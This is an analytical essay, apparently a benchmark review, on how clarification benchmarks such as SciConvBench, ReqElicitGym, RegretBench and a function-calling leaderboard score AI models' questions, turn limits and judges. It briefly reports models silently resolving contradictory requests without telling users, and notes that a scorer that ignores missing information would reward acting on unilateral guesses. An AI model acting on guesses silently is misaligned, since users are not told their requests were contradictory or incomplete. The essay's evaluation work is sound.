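| Precision | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| F1 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
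| Average turns to clarify (lower is better) | 1.00 | 3.25 |
| Turn-discounted rate, as published | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Turn-discounted rate, always divided by *K* perfect turns | 0.30 | 0.73 |

In one published result, the two main measures moved in opposite directions. When Jin and colleagues let DeepSeek V3.2 reason before each question, its interviews shrank from 11.4 turns to 5.7 and its coverage fell from 0.32 to 0.19, but its turn-discounted rate rose from 0.35 to 0.41. DeepSeek may have asked its good questions earlier, or the shorter interviews may have lowered the rate's divisor. The averages aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, so readers should always consider the turn-discounted rate together with coverage.

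### Why a correct specification is not enough

Since the user wants a correct specification, it may seem simplest to ignore the questions and mark only the result. Somasekharan and colleagues show what this misses. For each case, the judge makes three yes-or-no decisions:

- *R*: the final specification resolves every planted gap or contradiction.
- *G*: the assistant raised every one of them with the user, by asking or by giving an explicit warning.
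- *I*: the specification still describes the task the user intended.

The *final resolution rate* is the share of cases where *R* and *I* are both yes. Among these, *G* separates grounded resolutions from silent ones, so their rates should add up to the final rate.

The most extreme result comes from contradictory requests about partial differential equations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a final resolution rate of 31.5% (23 of 73 cases) but a grounded rate of 0%. Its clarification recall was also zero and its precision is blank, which suggests that it wrote every specification without asking any questions. Scoring only the specifications would count nearly a third of the cases as solved, even though no user learned that their request was contradictory.

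The same model did raise contradictions in solid mechanics, where 59.4% of its cases were grounded, so it had the ability but did not use it consistently. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a grounded rate of 86.3% on the equation cases, so other models could handle them.

A silent resolution matters because the guess is right only for some users. Two people could send the slab request from the first section word for word, one wanting the steady temperature and the other wanting to know how the slab heats up. Dropping the time term would solve the wrong problem for the second person. SciConvBench has only one hidden specification per request, so a common guess can score well every time.

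The choice between final and grounded resolution can also change how models rank. On fluid mechanics requests with contradictions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher than GPT-5.2 on final resolution (68.4% to 63.2%) but lower on grounded resolution (46.5% to 51.0%). The order reversed in the same way on requests with missing information. These leads are only a few points on about 150 cases each, so they could be due to chance.

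The grounded rate gives no partial credit, so an assistant that raises nine of ten missing items fails just like one that raises none. When information was missing in fluid mechanics cases, GPT-5.2 raised 66% of the items on average but fully grounded only 28.5% of the cases. Somasekharan and colleagues therefore also score each item separately. For numerical settings such as the solver, Gemini 2.5 Pro resolved and raised 87.7% of the contradictory items but only 11.5% of the missing ones.

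By definition, the grounded and silent rates should sum to the final rate, but the published figures do not always do so. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on fluid mechanics contradictions, the grounded rate of 65.2% and the silent rate of 2.6% sum to 67.8%, while the final rate is 84.5%. That sum almost matches the 67.7% of cases in which the specification kept the user's intent, so the final rate was probably calculated without the intent check. Subtracting the grounded rate from the final rate would therefore overstate silent resolution, giving 19.3% in this example instead of 2.6%.

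### A leaderboard that skips the question

A scorer can also ignore the point at which the assistant should ask a question. *Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, October 2026) examined the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely cited test of how well models use software tools. That part contains 800 tasks, and in half of them one turn lacks either a tool or information that the model needs. By the benchmark's own definition, the model should ask for what is missing.

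The scorer compares the model's tool calls with a reference list turn by turn. When the user's request leaves out necessary information, the list for that turn is empty, so the scorer skips it. In one task, the user wants to buy shares but does not say in which company. On that turn, the model gets no credit for asking and no penalty for ordering shares in a company it picked itself, though a wrong order can still fail the task later through its effect on the account. The user is a fixed script that cannot answer questions, and a model that asks again on a later turn instead of acting fails the whole task. The benchmark's maintainers once checked the incomplete turn but removed the check eight days later.

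Liu and Han found a fairer test inside the same benchmark. Each incomplete task has a twin in which nothing is missing, so the model should act in one and hold back in the other. They scored 223 such pairs with

½ × (share of complete turns on which the model acts + share of incomplete turns on which it holds back)

"Acting" means attempting a call that would change something, such as placing an order, but not one that only looks up information, such as a price. A model that always acts or never acts scores 50%. The recorded calls show what the model did, so no judge is needed.

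GPT-5.4 acted on 83.4% of the complete turns and did not act on 78.0% of the incomplete ones, for a paired score of 80.7%, the highest of seven models. On the same incomplete tasks, it ranked sixth under the official scorer, with 32.7%. Qwen3.6-27B ranked first under the official scorer but fifth on the paired score. The top six paired scores are within five points of each other, so GPT-5.4's first place is not secure, but the large gap between its two rankings still needs explaining.

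An experiment with the instructions explains much of it. When Liu and Han told GPT-5.4 to act immediately and not ask questions, its official score rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points, depending on the category. Its paired score changed by only 1.1 points, which could be chance, because the model acted more often whether or not information was missing. Telling another model, Gemma 4 31B, to ask before guessing raised its paired score by 4.5 points but lowered its official score in three of the four categories. Tuning a model to this leaderboard would therefore train it not to ask questions.

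The paired score shows only that the model refrained from acting, not whether it asked a good question. Liu and Han had a language model read the replies. By its count, when the tested model did not act, it asked for the missing information or reported the missing tool 86.5% of the time.

Requirements benchmarks could use the method with little extra work, since their builders usually start from a complete specification. Giving the assistant that specification as its opening request would show how often it asks questions when it doesn't need to. Fang and colleagues do something similar by including questions about their 80 complete tasks when they calculate precision.

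### Putting a price on the conversation

The overall score in RegretBench is a reward, which Ta and colleagues calculate for each run as

reward = *U* − *C* − *P*

*U* is 1 if the assistant settles on the meaning the user had in mind and 0 otherwise. *C* is the number of tokens the assistant produced multiplied by a fixed rate. *P* is the sum of penalties for events such as unsupported questions, contradictory replies from the user, questions asked after the meaning is clear, and forced final answers.

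K2Think V2 shows how much the price can matter. It found the right meaning in 74.5% of runs, more often than Qwen 3.5 Flash or DeepSeek V4 Flash with reasoning switched on. Those two earned rewards of 0.57 and 0.61, while K2Think earned −4.24. Its penalties averaged 0.48, but its token cost was 4.58, more than four times the value of a right answer. (The published components add up to −4.32, a discrepancy that makes no difference here.)

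K2Think used about three times as many turns as Gemini 3.1 Pro but had 33 times the token cost, so most of that cost came from long messages rather than extra questions. Some of that text may be reasoning that an ordinary user would never read. DeepSeek and Qwen had about the same token cost with reasoning on or off, which suggests that their reasoning was not counted, whereas K2Think's may have been. K2Think's negative reward is therefore weak evidence that it would annoy a user.

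The ranking at the top also depends on the penalty per token. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1 are practically tied, with rewards of 0.6586 and 0.6584. Gemini is right more often (83.9% against 79.3%) but uses more tokens. Halving the penalty would put Gemini ahead, 0.729 to 0.715, and doubling it would put GPT-4.1 ahead, 0.545 to 0.519.

For *regret*, the good questioner that sets the standard is a program called the reference planner:

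regret = reference planner's reward − assistant's reward

Adding each model's reward to its regret gives the planner's reward, which is between 0.995 and 0.998 for all but one of the tested models. The planner therefore almost always finds the right meaning and loses almost no reward for asking questions, probably because it selects stored variables instead of writing sentences. Any real assistant has to write something, so some regret is unavoidable. Because the planner's reward is nearly constant, regret ranks the models almost exactly as reward does.

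*Normalised regret* divides regret by the difference between the planner's reward and that of the best strategy that answers immediately. A value of 0 means the model matches the planner, and 1 means it does no better than answering without asking. Llama 4 Scout found the right meaning in 79.5% of runs and had a normalised regret of 0.97. K2-V2 almost never asked anything, was right in 39.1% of runs, and had a normalised regret of 1.02. After the benchmark's deductions for asking, Llama therefore earned little more reward than the best strategy that answers immediately, although it was right about twice as often as K2-V2.

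A customer about to pay for a website would be unlikely to accept this balance. Ta and colleagues acknowledge that some applications need a different one, especially when mistakes are serious. A requirements benchmark that adopted this reward would have to weigh the penalty for each question against the harm of building the wrong thing, and should probably not penalize the length of the specification, which has to be long. It would be safer to report success, number of questions and penalties separately and show how the ranking changes as the penalty per question varies.

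The benchmark also treats all possible meanings of a request as equally likely. Among real users, one meaning is often more common, so a sensible guess would succeed more often than it does here, and asking a question would help less.

### How far the judge can be trusted

Coverage, recall and grounded resolution depend on how a language model judges the conversation. Somasekharan and colleagues had one expert mark 80 conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts, then compared the expert's marks with those of three judge models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6). The table gives the range across the three models.

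| Decision | Kappa | Same verdict as the expert |
|---|---|---|
| The specification resolves every planted problem | 0.64–0.70 | 87.5% |
| The resolution is grounded | 0.47–0.55 | 71–76% |
| The assistant stays consistent with the user's answers | 0.10–0.22 | 69–85% |
| The assistant explicitly flags the contradiction (40 cases) | 0.14–0.19 | 45–53% |
| The specification keeps the user's intent | 0.05–0.09 | 51–68% |

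The judges are fairly reliable on whether a specification is correct, but much less reliable on whether the resolution is grounded, which is the benchmark's main measure. Grounding judgments from Gemini, the default judge, differed from the expert's in 23 of the 80 cases. In the hydraulic jump case, the expert and Claude gave the assistant credit for pointing out that Bernoulli's equation did not apply, while GPT-5.2 gave none.

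On clarification recall, the judges' scores differed from the expert's by 0.02 to 0.06 on average. An error that small can still reverse the all-or-nothing verdict on whether a case is grounded. If the assistant raised all ten items and a judge overlooks one, recall falls only from 1.0 to 0.9, but the case no longer counts as grounded. Recall is therefore the safer measure for comparing assistants whose grounded rates are close.

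Gemini's grounding errors also seem to be mostly of one kind. Agreement of 71.2% and a kappa of 0.47 imply chance agreement of (0.712 − 0.47)/(1 − 0.47), or about 46%. Chance agreement can fall below 50% only if one rater calls most cases grounded and the other calls most not grounded. With only 23 disagreements, the same rater must then have said "grounded" in nearly all of them. Somasekharan and colleagues chose the sample so that earlier automatic verdicts had marked about three in ten cases as grounded, so Gemini is probably the stricter rater. If so, the published grounded rates are too low, and some resolutions were wrongly counted as silent.

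The decision about intent is the least reliable, with agreement barely above chance, yet a case must pass it to count as grounded. In the fluid mechanics example above, this decision appears to account for the gap between the 84.5% of cases with a correct resolution and the 67.8% that count as grounded or silent. An unreliable verdict may therefore have changed that result by almost 17 points.

These comparisons all depend on one expert, and a second might have agreed with the judges more often. Every conversation in the sample came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also the default judge for the whole benchmark and had the highest grounded rate on contradictions in all four subjects. The expert marked no other assistant's conversations, so the check cannot show whether the judge favours its own model.

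For the judge in ReqElicitGym, Jin and colleagues report a kappa of 0.73 with human annotators on whether a question was relevant, no false alarms, and a miss rate of 9%. These figures are inconsistent if the judge missed 9% of the relevant questions. If a quarter of all questions were relevant, for example, kappa would be about 0.94. The figures would be consistent if the misses were 9% of *all* questions, but the judge would then have overlooked about 36% of the relevant ones. DeepSeek's true coverage, reported as 0.32, would be roughly 0.35 on the first reading and 0.50 on the second. Until someone checks the transcripts and annotations to see which reading is right, the ranking of the models is safer to use than the claim that they uncover less than a third of what customers want.

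## Choosing the turn limit

An assistant gets credit only for questions it asks before reaching the turn limit, so the limit can change any of these scores and the ranking of the assistants. In *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026), a benchmark for search assistants, one model led when the limit was one or two questions and another led when it was three.

One reason to limit turns is the cost of running the benchmark. A language model processes the conversation again at every turn, so the total amount of text it processes grows faster than the number of turns. If every exchange adds the same amount of text, a 20-turn run requires processing 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 exchanges, compared with 55 for a ten-turn run. In ReqElicitGym, the judge and the simulated user also reprocess the conversation.

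Some assistants also don't stop on their own. Jin and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 without explicit reasoning averaged 19.98 turns out of 20, while GLM-4.7 averaged 3.86. A real user would probably have left long before GPT-5.2 ran out of questions, but simulated users rarely leave. Finally, a common limit gives every assistant the same opportunity, which is the reason Ta and colleagues give for using one setting throughout RegretBench.

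| Benchmark | Limit | Stated purpose or basis |
|---|---|---|
| RegretBench | 5 questioning turns | The same conditions for every assistant |
| VagueBench | 10 turns | A cap on conversations that have not already ended |
| SciConvBench | 11 turns | Ten planted problems at most, plus the specification |
| ReqElicitGym | 20 turns | One of the software's general settings |
| ReqClarifyBench | 20 rounds | Room to clarify without excessive length |
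| The Lean specification study | 3 or 10 questions | A comparison of two allowances |

Only the SciConvBench limit comes with a calculation. For ReqClarifyBench, *Don't Guess, Just Ask* cites earlier work, including ReqElicitGym, as precedent for its limit of 20 turns. But a ReqElicitGym scenario has about six hidden requirements, while a ReqClarifyBench document has 193 on average, though most of these are much smaller than ReqElicitGym's.

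Twenty questions cannot cover a document of that size. The most productive combination in the study was Gemini 3.1 Pro with the Expert Nitpicker, the persona that gives detailed answers. Each question clarified 3.5 requirements on average, so 20 questions would clarify about 70 of the 193. That estimate is optimistic, because Gemini usually stopped after two or three rounds and later questions would probably have yielded less. An assistant therefore has to infer most of the document from general knowledge and ask only about what it can't infer. ReqClarifyBench can test how an assistant chooses its questions, but a requirement missing from the final document isn't necessarily one the assistant should have asked about.

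### Testing the case for eleven turns

Somasekharan and colleagues argue that 11 turns are enough "in principle" to find ten planted problems and produce a specification. With ten problems, this holds only if every question finds a new one.

GPT-5.2, the best of their five assistants at drawing out missing information, did not manage that. Depending on the subject, between 68% and 75% of its questions in those cases targeted a planted gap. Suppose each question has a chance *p* of finding a new problem, whatever the earlier questions found. The chance that *n* questions find at least *m* problems is then

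P = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*ʲ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for *j* = *m* to *n*

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose which *j* questions succeed. With *n* = 10 and *p* = 0.75, the results are:

| Problems in the case | Chance that ten questions find them all |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.06 |

An assistant this good would therefore run out of turns in almost every case with ten problems. To have a 92% chance of finding all ten, it would need to ask 16 questions, which requires a limit of 17 turns.

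Such large cases must be uncommon, however. The paper counts 10,595 missing items in 570 cases. That would be more than 18 per case, so the total must combine the runs of all five assistants. Dividing by five gives an average of 3.7 missing items per case and, in the other half of the benchmark, 1.2 contradictions per case. With four missing items and *p* = 0.75, ten questions are enough more than 99% of the time. The limit is therefore generous for a typical case but too tight for the largest ones, where the grounded rate requires the assistant to raise every item.

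The calculation assumes that questions succeed or fail independently, which is unlikely. An assistant that understands a problem well will ask several good questions in a row, and one that misunderstands it will ask several bad ones. Suppose *p* is 0.95 in half the cases and 0.55 in the other half, so the average is still 0.75. The chance of finding ten problems with ten questions rises from 0.06 to 0.30, but the chance of finding at least five falls from 0.98 to 0.87.

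Later questions in a conversation also tend to succeed less often, because an assistant usually asks about the obvious gaps first. It may never ask about some gaps, however many turns it has. Most of the tested assistants, for example, seldom asked about missing numerical settings. Precision measured on finished conversations does not show this decline, since an assistant often stops when it has no more good questions. The true value of *p* for additional questions is therefore probably below 0.75.

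Contradictions show the same problem more clearly. In cases with a planted contradiction, between 25% and 65% of GPT-5.2's questions were about it, depending on the subject. One good question is enough for a case with one contradiction, so an assistant that asks ten others has not noticed it, and a longer limit would help little.

A rough version of the same check gives a worse result for ReqElicitGym. DeepSeek V3.2, which had the highest coverage, found about two of six hidden requirements in an average of 11.4 turns, or about one every six turns. At that rate, it would find between three and four in 20 turns and need about 36 turns to find all six. The judge may have missed some relevant questions, so the real rate could be higher. Still, a limit based only on the number of hidden requirements can be much too low when most questions don't uncover one.

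### What counts as a turn

The number of questions a turn limit allows depends on what the benchmark counts as a turn. SciConvBench counts the final specification as a turn. RegretBench counts only the questions, so an assistant can ask five and then answer. Zhang and colleagues write that an assistant in VagueBench either asks or answers on each turn. Read literally, this means their limit of ten allows nine questions if the assistant is to answer without being forced to. In ReqElicitGym, ending the interview uses a turn, so an assistant can ask 19 questions and end the interview itself, or ask 20 and be cut off.

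The Lean study, *Eliciting Specifications*, avoids this ambiguity by limiting questions directly. The assistant can analyse the task beforehand and write its refined description afterwards without either counting towards the limit.

The way turns are counted can vary even within one paper. Somasekharan and colleagues report that 17.6% of GPT-5.2's conversations about missing information reached 11 turns, yet they give the 95th percentile as ten. With more than 5% of conversations at 11 turns, it would have to be 11. The percentiles probably count only the questions and leave out the specification, since the transcripts in the paper also number only the questions. Anyone who compares average lengths across benchmarks should check how each one counts turns, because one turn is a large difference when the typical conversation has three or four.

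A turn limit caps the number of questions only if the assistant must ask one question per turn. Otherwise, an assistant could put 30 questions into its first message and finish in two turns. SciConvBench and ReqElicitGym both require one question per turn.

One question in VagueBench can release several hidden items, so its ten turns can bring in more information than the ten questions in SciConvBench. A complete message contains six intents and details on average, and some of these remain visible in the opening request, so ten turns should be ample for an assistant that asks about the right things. The conversation ends as soon as the assistant has recovered every hidden item. This saves money, but it means that a successful assistant doesn't have to decide when to stop, as it would have to with a real user.

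The one-question rule makes scoring easier but can make the interview longer. People often ask two related questions together, and the customer can answer both in one message, but under the rule this takes two turns. A builder who wants to allow grouped questions could instead count the separate pieces of information requested. The judge would then have to divide each message into questions, and its errors would affect when the limit is reached as well as the score.

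### How long people's interviews are

The 33 interviews that Jin and colleagues replayed contain 555 interviewer turns, or about 17 per interview. The average is 15.5 for the salon interviews and 17.9 for the ski resort interviews, so a 20-turn limit looks realistic.

But these were student interviews capped at 15 minutes, so they show how many turns fit into that time, at a little under a minute each, not how many an analyst needs. Some turns were probably greetings, acknowledgements or summaries rather than questions. An analyst on a paid project could also come back for a second interview.

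A customer who is happy to talk for 15 minutes may be unwilling to type 17 answers, or may prefer to type a few at a time over several days. To base the turn limit on human behavior, a benchmark builder would need to observe people using a chat assistant for their own projects and record when they stop replying, and whether they stop because they are satisfied or tired of answering.

### Telling the assistant about the limit

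The instructions Somasekharan and colleagues publish for their assistants don't mention a turn limit. They tell the assistant to keep asking until a competent professional could do the task without making assumptions. The first sign of a limit is a message that begins "Time is up" and orders the assistant to write the specification.

An assistant that doesn't know the turn limit has little reason to prioritize its questions. Suppose a request leaves four details open, and the assistant's best guesses about them would be right with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. If it can ask about all four, the order makes no difference. If the run ends after two questions and the assistant used them on the first two details, the chance that both remaining guesses are right is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, assuming the guesses are independent. If it used them on the last two, the chance is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.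 An assistant that knew it had only two questions could choose to ask about the last two details.

Hiding the turn limit tests whether the assistant asks the most important questions first in case the interview ends early. This is a reasonable skill to test, since real customers sometimes leave without warning. But people often say how much time they have, and an assistant that has been led to expect a full interview is not making a mistake by working through a subject in a logical order. Stating the limit tests whether the assistant can plan its questions to fit the number of turns available.

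The assistant in *Eliciting Specifications* has a stated question budget. It lists the decisions that the task description leaves open and selects which to ask about, and it can stop before using the whole budget. It asked about 2.6 questions on average with a budget of three and about seven with a budget of ten, so raising the budget by seven added only between four and five questions. As the paper points out, the study therefore compares two budgets and cannot show the effect of asking any particular number of questions.

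An assistant that is told the limit may treat it as a target and ask ten questions when three would do. Showing only the number of questions remaining might not prevent this. Builders could test for it by running the same cases with stated limits of 5, 10 and 20 and checking whether the assistant asks more questions as the limit rises, even in cases that need only two.

If the turn limit is hidden from the assistant, researchers can calculate coverage at any shorter limit from one set of transcripts. Because the assistant doesn't know when the run will end, its first five turns in a 20-turn run are the same as they would have been with a limit of five, apart from random variation. If the assistant is told the limit, researchers need separate runs for each length. Even with a hidden limit, they would still have to collect a final specification at each cut-off to judge its quality.

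### Charging for each question

A benchmark can penalize each question instead of limiting the assistant to ten. The assistant should then ask a question only if the expected improvement in the result outweighs the penalty.

RegretBench penalizes token use. The average penalties that Ta and colleagues report for cooperative, vague and contradictory users suggest that each extra question lowers the score by 0.05 to 0.09, where the right answer is worth 1. An extra question therefore improves the expected score only if it raises the chance of finding the right meaning by more than five to nine percentage points.

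A penalty for each question rewards an assistant for stopping at the right time, which a limit alone does not do, but the right size for the penalty depends on the task. Avoiding a wrong guess about a restaurant might justify one or two questions, while avoiding one about a payroll system could justify fifty. RegretBench also keeps its five-question limit, since a penalty does not stop an assistant that ignores it. With the cooperative user, most models average well below that limit. On the open-domain questions, all of them except K2Think V2 asked fewer than 2.2 questions on average, and the three models tested on product searches averaged between 2.1 and 2.9.

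Zhang and colleagues put a price on length during training. The reward for a complete conversation is

reward = *F*₁ − λ*L*

where *F*₁ measures how well the final answer covers what the user wanted, *L* is the number of exchanges and λ is the price of each. A question that uncovers nothing gets a value one λ below the average for that point in the conversation. At test time, they return to a fixed limit and report the number of hidden items recovered per turn. That measure shares a weakness with the turn-discounted rate in ReqElicitGym, because an assistant that recovers one item with its only question scores 1.0, while one that recovers six items in ten turns scores 0.6.

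### A user who runs out of patience

A simulated user could also end the conversation itself. The patience setting in RegretBench is a step in this direction. A more developed version would give a skilled interviewer more time than a poor one.

For example, suppose the user has a 20% chance of leaving after each question that uncovers nothing and never leaves after a useful one. An assistant whose questions are useful 75% of the time has a 5% chance of losing the user after each question (0.25 × 0.20) and can expect to ask about 20. If only 25% of its questions are useful, that chance rises to 15% and it can expect to ask fewer than seven.

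However, nobody has measured the 20%. It probably varies with the customer and the product, and a wrong value would distort the scores less visibly than a fixed limit would. Random departures also add noise, so the benchmark would need more runs per case. Instructing a language model to be impatient may not work, since the shopper in ConvApparel that relied on written instructions remained unnaturally patient even though it was allowed to quit. Software that counts wasted questions would be more dependable.

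### Ending when the user's aims are settled

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) has no fixed number of turns. It replays recorded sessions between developers and coding agents, using new agents and a simulated version of each developer. A language model first turns each recording into a list of the developer's aims. Each aim has criteria for satisfying it and, where needed, conditions for raising it, such as a test failing.

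After each of the agent's turns, the simulated user checks which criteria the agent has met and which aims have become relevant. The session ends when every aim is satisfied, dropped or abandoned. The user abandons an aim if the agent makes no progress on it for several turns, and the session also ends if no aim changes status for several turns in a row. This still requires choosing a number of turns, but that number limits the turns without progress rather than the total, so a project with 30 requirements can take longer than one with three.

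The score then takes account of how much work the user had to do:

score = *s* × (*n*_real + 1)/(*n*_sim + 1)

Here *s* is the share of the session's goals that the agent met. The other two numbers count the messages that the real and the simulated user sent after the opening request. If the real user sent five messages, an agent that meets 80% of the goals scores 0.80 when the simulated user also sends five, but only 0.8 × 6/9 = 0.53 when the simulated user has to send eight.

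A small difference in the number of user messages can lead to different scores for agents that otherwise do equally well. Claude Opus 5.5 met 65.3% of the goals and Claude Sonnet 5.5 met 65.1%, but the simulated users sent an average of 6.4 messages to Opus and 6.7 to Sonnet. Opus scored 81.6 and Sonnet 78.0 (the formula's result multiplied by 100).

The reward for brevity can also be too large. In the example with five real messages, an agent that meets half the goals after two messages scores 0.5 × 6/3 = 1.00, more than the agent that met 80% after five. An agent can't end the session by declaring itself finished, but the user stops sending messages if the agent makes no progress. Getting stuck early could therefore raise an agent's score for the goals it had already met. Capping the multiplier at 1 would remove this bonus while still penalizing extra messages.

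The simulated user causes some of the extra messages. In a separate test with 89 sessions, 52% of the replays contained at least one request for work that the real developer had never asked for. In a study with 16 developers who saw replays of their own sessions, three complained that their simulated selves kept insisting on things they would have let go. Both errors would lengthen a session and lower the agent's score. Counting messages also treats a one-word reply the same as a page of corrections, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the count only approximates the effort of reading and writing.

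Runs without a turn limit still had a time limit. Kim and colleagues left seven of 65 tasks out of their comparison of five models because an agent could not finish within the time allowed.

The ending rule would be fairly easy to adapt to a requirements benchmark, which already has a list of hidden requirements to track. The benchmark could end an interview after, say, five questions in a row that uncover nothing, and keep a high overall limit as a safeguard. The burden formula is harder to adapt because most hidden specifications don't come with a recorded conversation, so there is no *n*_real. Substituting the number of hidden requirements would mean assuming that a good interviewer needs exactly one question for each.

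## How scores change with the number of questions allowed

A higher question limit lets an assistant learn more, but in published tests scores often level off after a few questions and sometimes fall.

### One, two or three questions before a search

*Clarify-Then-Search*, from August 2026, tested seven models on 518 queries built from real searches on Baidu, the Chinese search engine. Each query has a full version and a vague version with details such as the date, the place or the exact subject removed. The model being tested sees the vague version and writes one, two or three questions. A simulated user answers from the full query, or replies "unknown" if it doesn't contain the answer. Another model rewrites the vague query using only these answers, and a search agent called WebDancer then researches the rewritten query. The score is the share of a fixed list of facts that the agent's answer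 contains, weighted by importance. The list comes from an earlier run on the full query.

Without any questions, the score is 19.4 out of 100.

| Assistant | 1 question | 2 questions | 3 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 26.5 | 27.1 | 26.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.9 | 26.2 | 27.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.9 | 26.9 | 27.1 |
| ERNIE-4.5-Turbo | 23.5 | 26.4 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.2 | 26.6 | 26.5 |
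| Kimi K2 | 22.7 | 25.6 | 26.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 22.5 | 26.0 | 26.2 |

The second question adds about three points for the four models that started lowest and at most one point for the others. With three questions, GPT-5.2 drops from first place to sixth, and ERNIE, Baidu's own model, takes the lead.

When an assistant can ask three questions instead of one, it matters whether they ask about different things, as well as whether each is a good question. With one question, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 did equally well, each getting "unknown" in reply 62% of the time. If two further questions had the same chance of failing, independently of the first, 24% of dialogues (0.62³) would produce no usable answer. The actual share with three questions was 18.9% for GPT-5.2 but 41.7% for Qwen3. Qwen3's third question hardly helped, since the share was already down to 44.6% with two.

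In a real conversation, a longer sequence also lets early answers improve later questions. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a question as how much its answer is expected to improve the quality of the best result. The paper points out that a question with little value of its own can still be worth asking if its answer makes later questions better. For example, "Who will use the website?" settles no feature, but the answer may tell the assistant which features to ask about. It would be a good first question if ten were allowed, but a poor choice if only one were. *Clarify-Then-Search* can't reward this kind of planning, because the assistant has to write all its questions before it sees any answers.

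The number of usable answers does not explain the scores well, however. With three questions, GPT-5.2 got an average of 1.25 usable answers per query and ERNIE got 0.85, yet ERNIE scored two points higher. Qwen3 got 0.78 and scored about the same as GPT-5.2. The paper attributes ERNIE's lead to choosing good questions throughout the sequence, which fits these figures only if the answers ERNIE got were more valuable.

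ERNIE also plays the simulated user, rewrites the queries and judges the results, so its questions may simply suit the rest of the system. The paper compares judges only for runs where one question was allowed, and ERNIE trailed GPT-5.2 in those runs. The comparison shows no sign of bias towards ERNIE when it is the judge, since GPT-5.2 led by 3.0 points with ERNIE as judge, 0.8 with Claude and 0.3 with GPT.

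Chance could also explain some of these small differences. The paper's confidence intervals imply a standard error of about 0.8 points for each model's gain from one question. If comparisons at three questions are about as precise, ERNIE's lead over GPT-5.2 is probably real, but ERNIE's 1.2-point lead over Gemini and GPT-5.2's drop from two questions to three might be due to chance.

### Up to three questions or up to ten

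*Eliciting Specifications* tested higher limits of three and ten questions on 189 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked the questions, played the simulated developer and wrote a description of what it had learned. One of four models then turned this description into a formal specification in Lean. The table gives the share of specifications that compiled and passed every check.

| Model that writes the Lean | No questions | Up to 3 | Up to 10 |
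|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 59.3% | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.8% | 64.6% | 64.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.5% | 64.0% | 60.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.3% | 57.7% | 56.1% |

None of the four combinations solved more tasks with the higher limit. The best combination, which used GPT-5.6, scored 6.3 points higher at both limits than it did without questions. With up to three questions, it solved 24 tasks that it had failed without questions and failed 12 that it had solved. The 95% confidence interval for its gain runs from 0 to 12.7 points. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 did everything itself, it solved five fewer tasks at the lower limit and eight fewer at the higher one than it did without questions, but losses of that size could easily be due to chance.

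The assistant used up its questions in 76% to 80% of runs with a limit of three, but in only 21% to 25% of runs with a limit of ten. The lower limit therefore often stopped an assistant that would have asked more, though the extra questions did not raise the overall score. With GPT-5.6, the total was the same under both limits, while the higher limit brought four fewer successes on the benchmark's basic tasks and four more on its advanced ones.

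More information can make the result worse because a model still has to express all of it in Lean. Without questions, 162 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 189 specifications compiled. With up to three questions, 147 did, and with up to ten, 145. Among those that compiled, the share that passed every check was 70% without questions, 74% with up to three, and 73% with up to ten. The questions may have improved the content of Sonnet's specifications while making them harder to write as valid code. This comparison is only suggestive, because different tasks compiled each time.

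Most of the decline was in the postconditions, the rules a correct output must satisfy. Sonnet wrote 13 fewer postconditions that ruled out wrong outputs at the lower limit and 19 fewer at the higher one. Its preconditions, which define the allowed inputs, improved on one of their two checks, but a specification fails if either part is wrong.

One task that GPT-5.6 lost shows how this happens. Without questions, it defined the output exactly, as the result of filtering a list. After the dialogue, it described which elements the output should contain and required them to form a sublist of the input. Such a description can allow wrong outputs. For example, if a function should keep the even numbers from the list 2, 2, 3, the output 2 contains the right value and is a sublist of the input, but it is missing the second 2.

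Asking questions sometimes raised the score without improving the assistant's understanding of the task. One task, for example, calls for a function that finds the longest common prefix of two lists. The checks found no errors in the specification that Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote without questions, but the checking software could not reach a verdict on some of the tests, which counts as a failure. In the dialogue, Sonnet asked how many conditions the postcondition should have and what each one was. The simulated developer listed all five from the reference solution, and the software could verify the specification that Gemini wrote from them. The developer wanted the same function in both cases, but the answers gave the assistant wording that the software could check.

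### When the missing information runs out

*Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (Cohen, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested four question limits on medical records. The system drafts a document from the transcript of a doctor's visit, then asks the doctor one question at a time and updates the draft after each answer. It can stop whenever it has nothing useful to ask. The simulated doctor sees the original transcript and the correct result, and answers in at most five words. Claude Opus 4.6 played every role, including the judge.

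| Task | No questions | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | Up to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit notes, 3,000 real visits | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.7 | 48.8 |
| Diagnosis codes, same visits | 31.4 | 38.7 | 43.0 | 44.3 |
| Medical orders, 100 intact transcripts | 70.5 | 69.5 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| Medical orders, same transcripts with parts removed | 51.7 | 59.8 | 65.5 | 65.9 |

The two rows for medical orders show that the effect of asking questions depends on whether information is missing. Five questions raised the score by 14 points when the researchers had removed parts of the conversation, but questions lowered it slightly when the transcript was intact.

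On the real visits, Cohen and colleagues found that about 9% of the 21,309 questions lowered the score. In 39% of these cases, the system had asked about something that the draft or transcript already settled. In 40%, the answer added nothing, but the system rewrote the document anyway and introduced an error. An assistant that revises its specification after every "I don't care" also risks introducing errors, and could avoid this by leaving the draft unchanged when an answer contains no new information.

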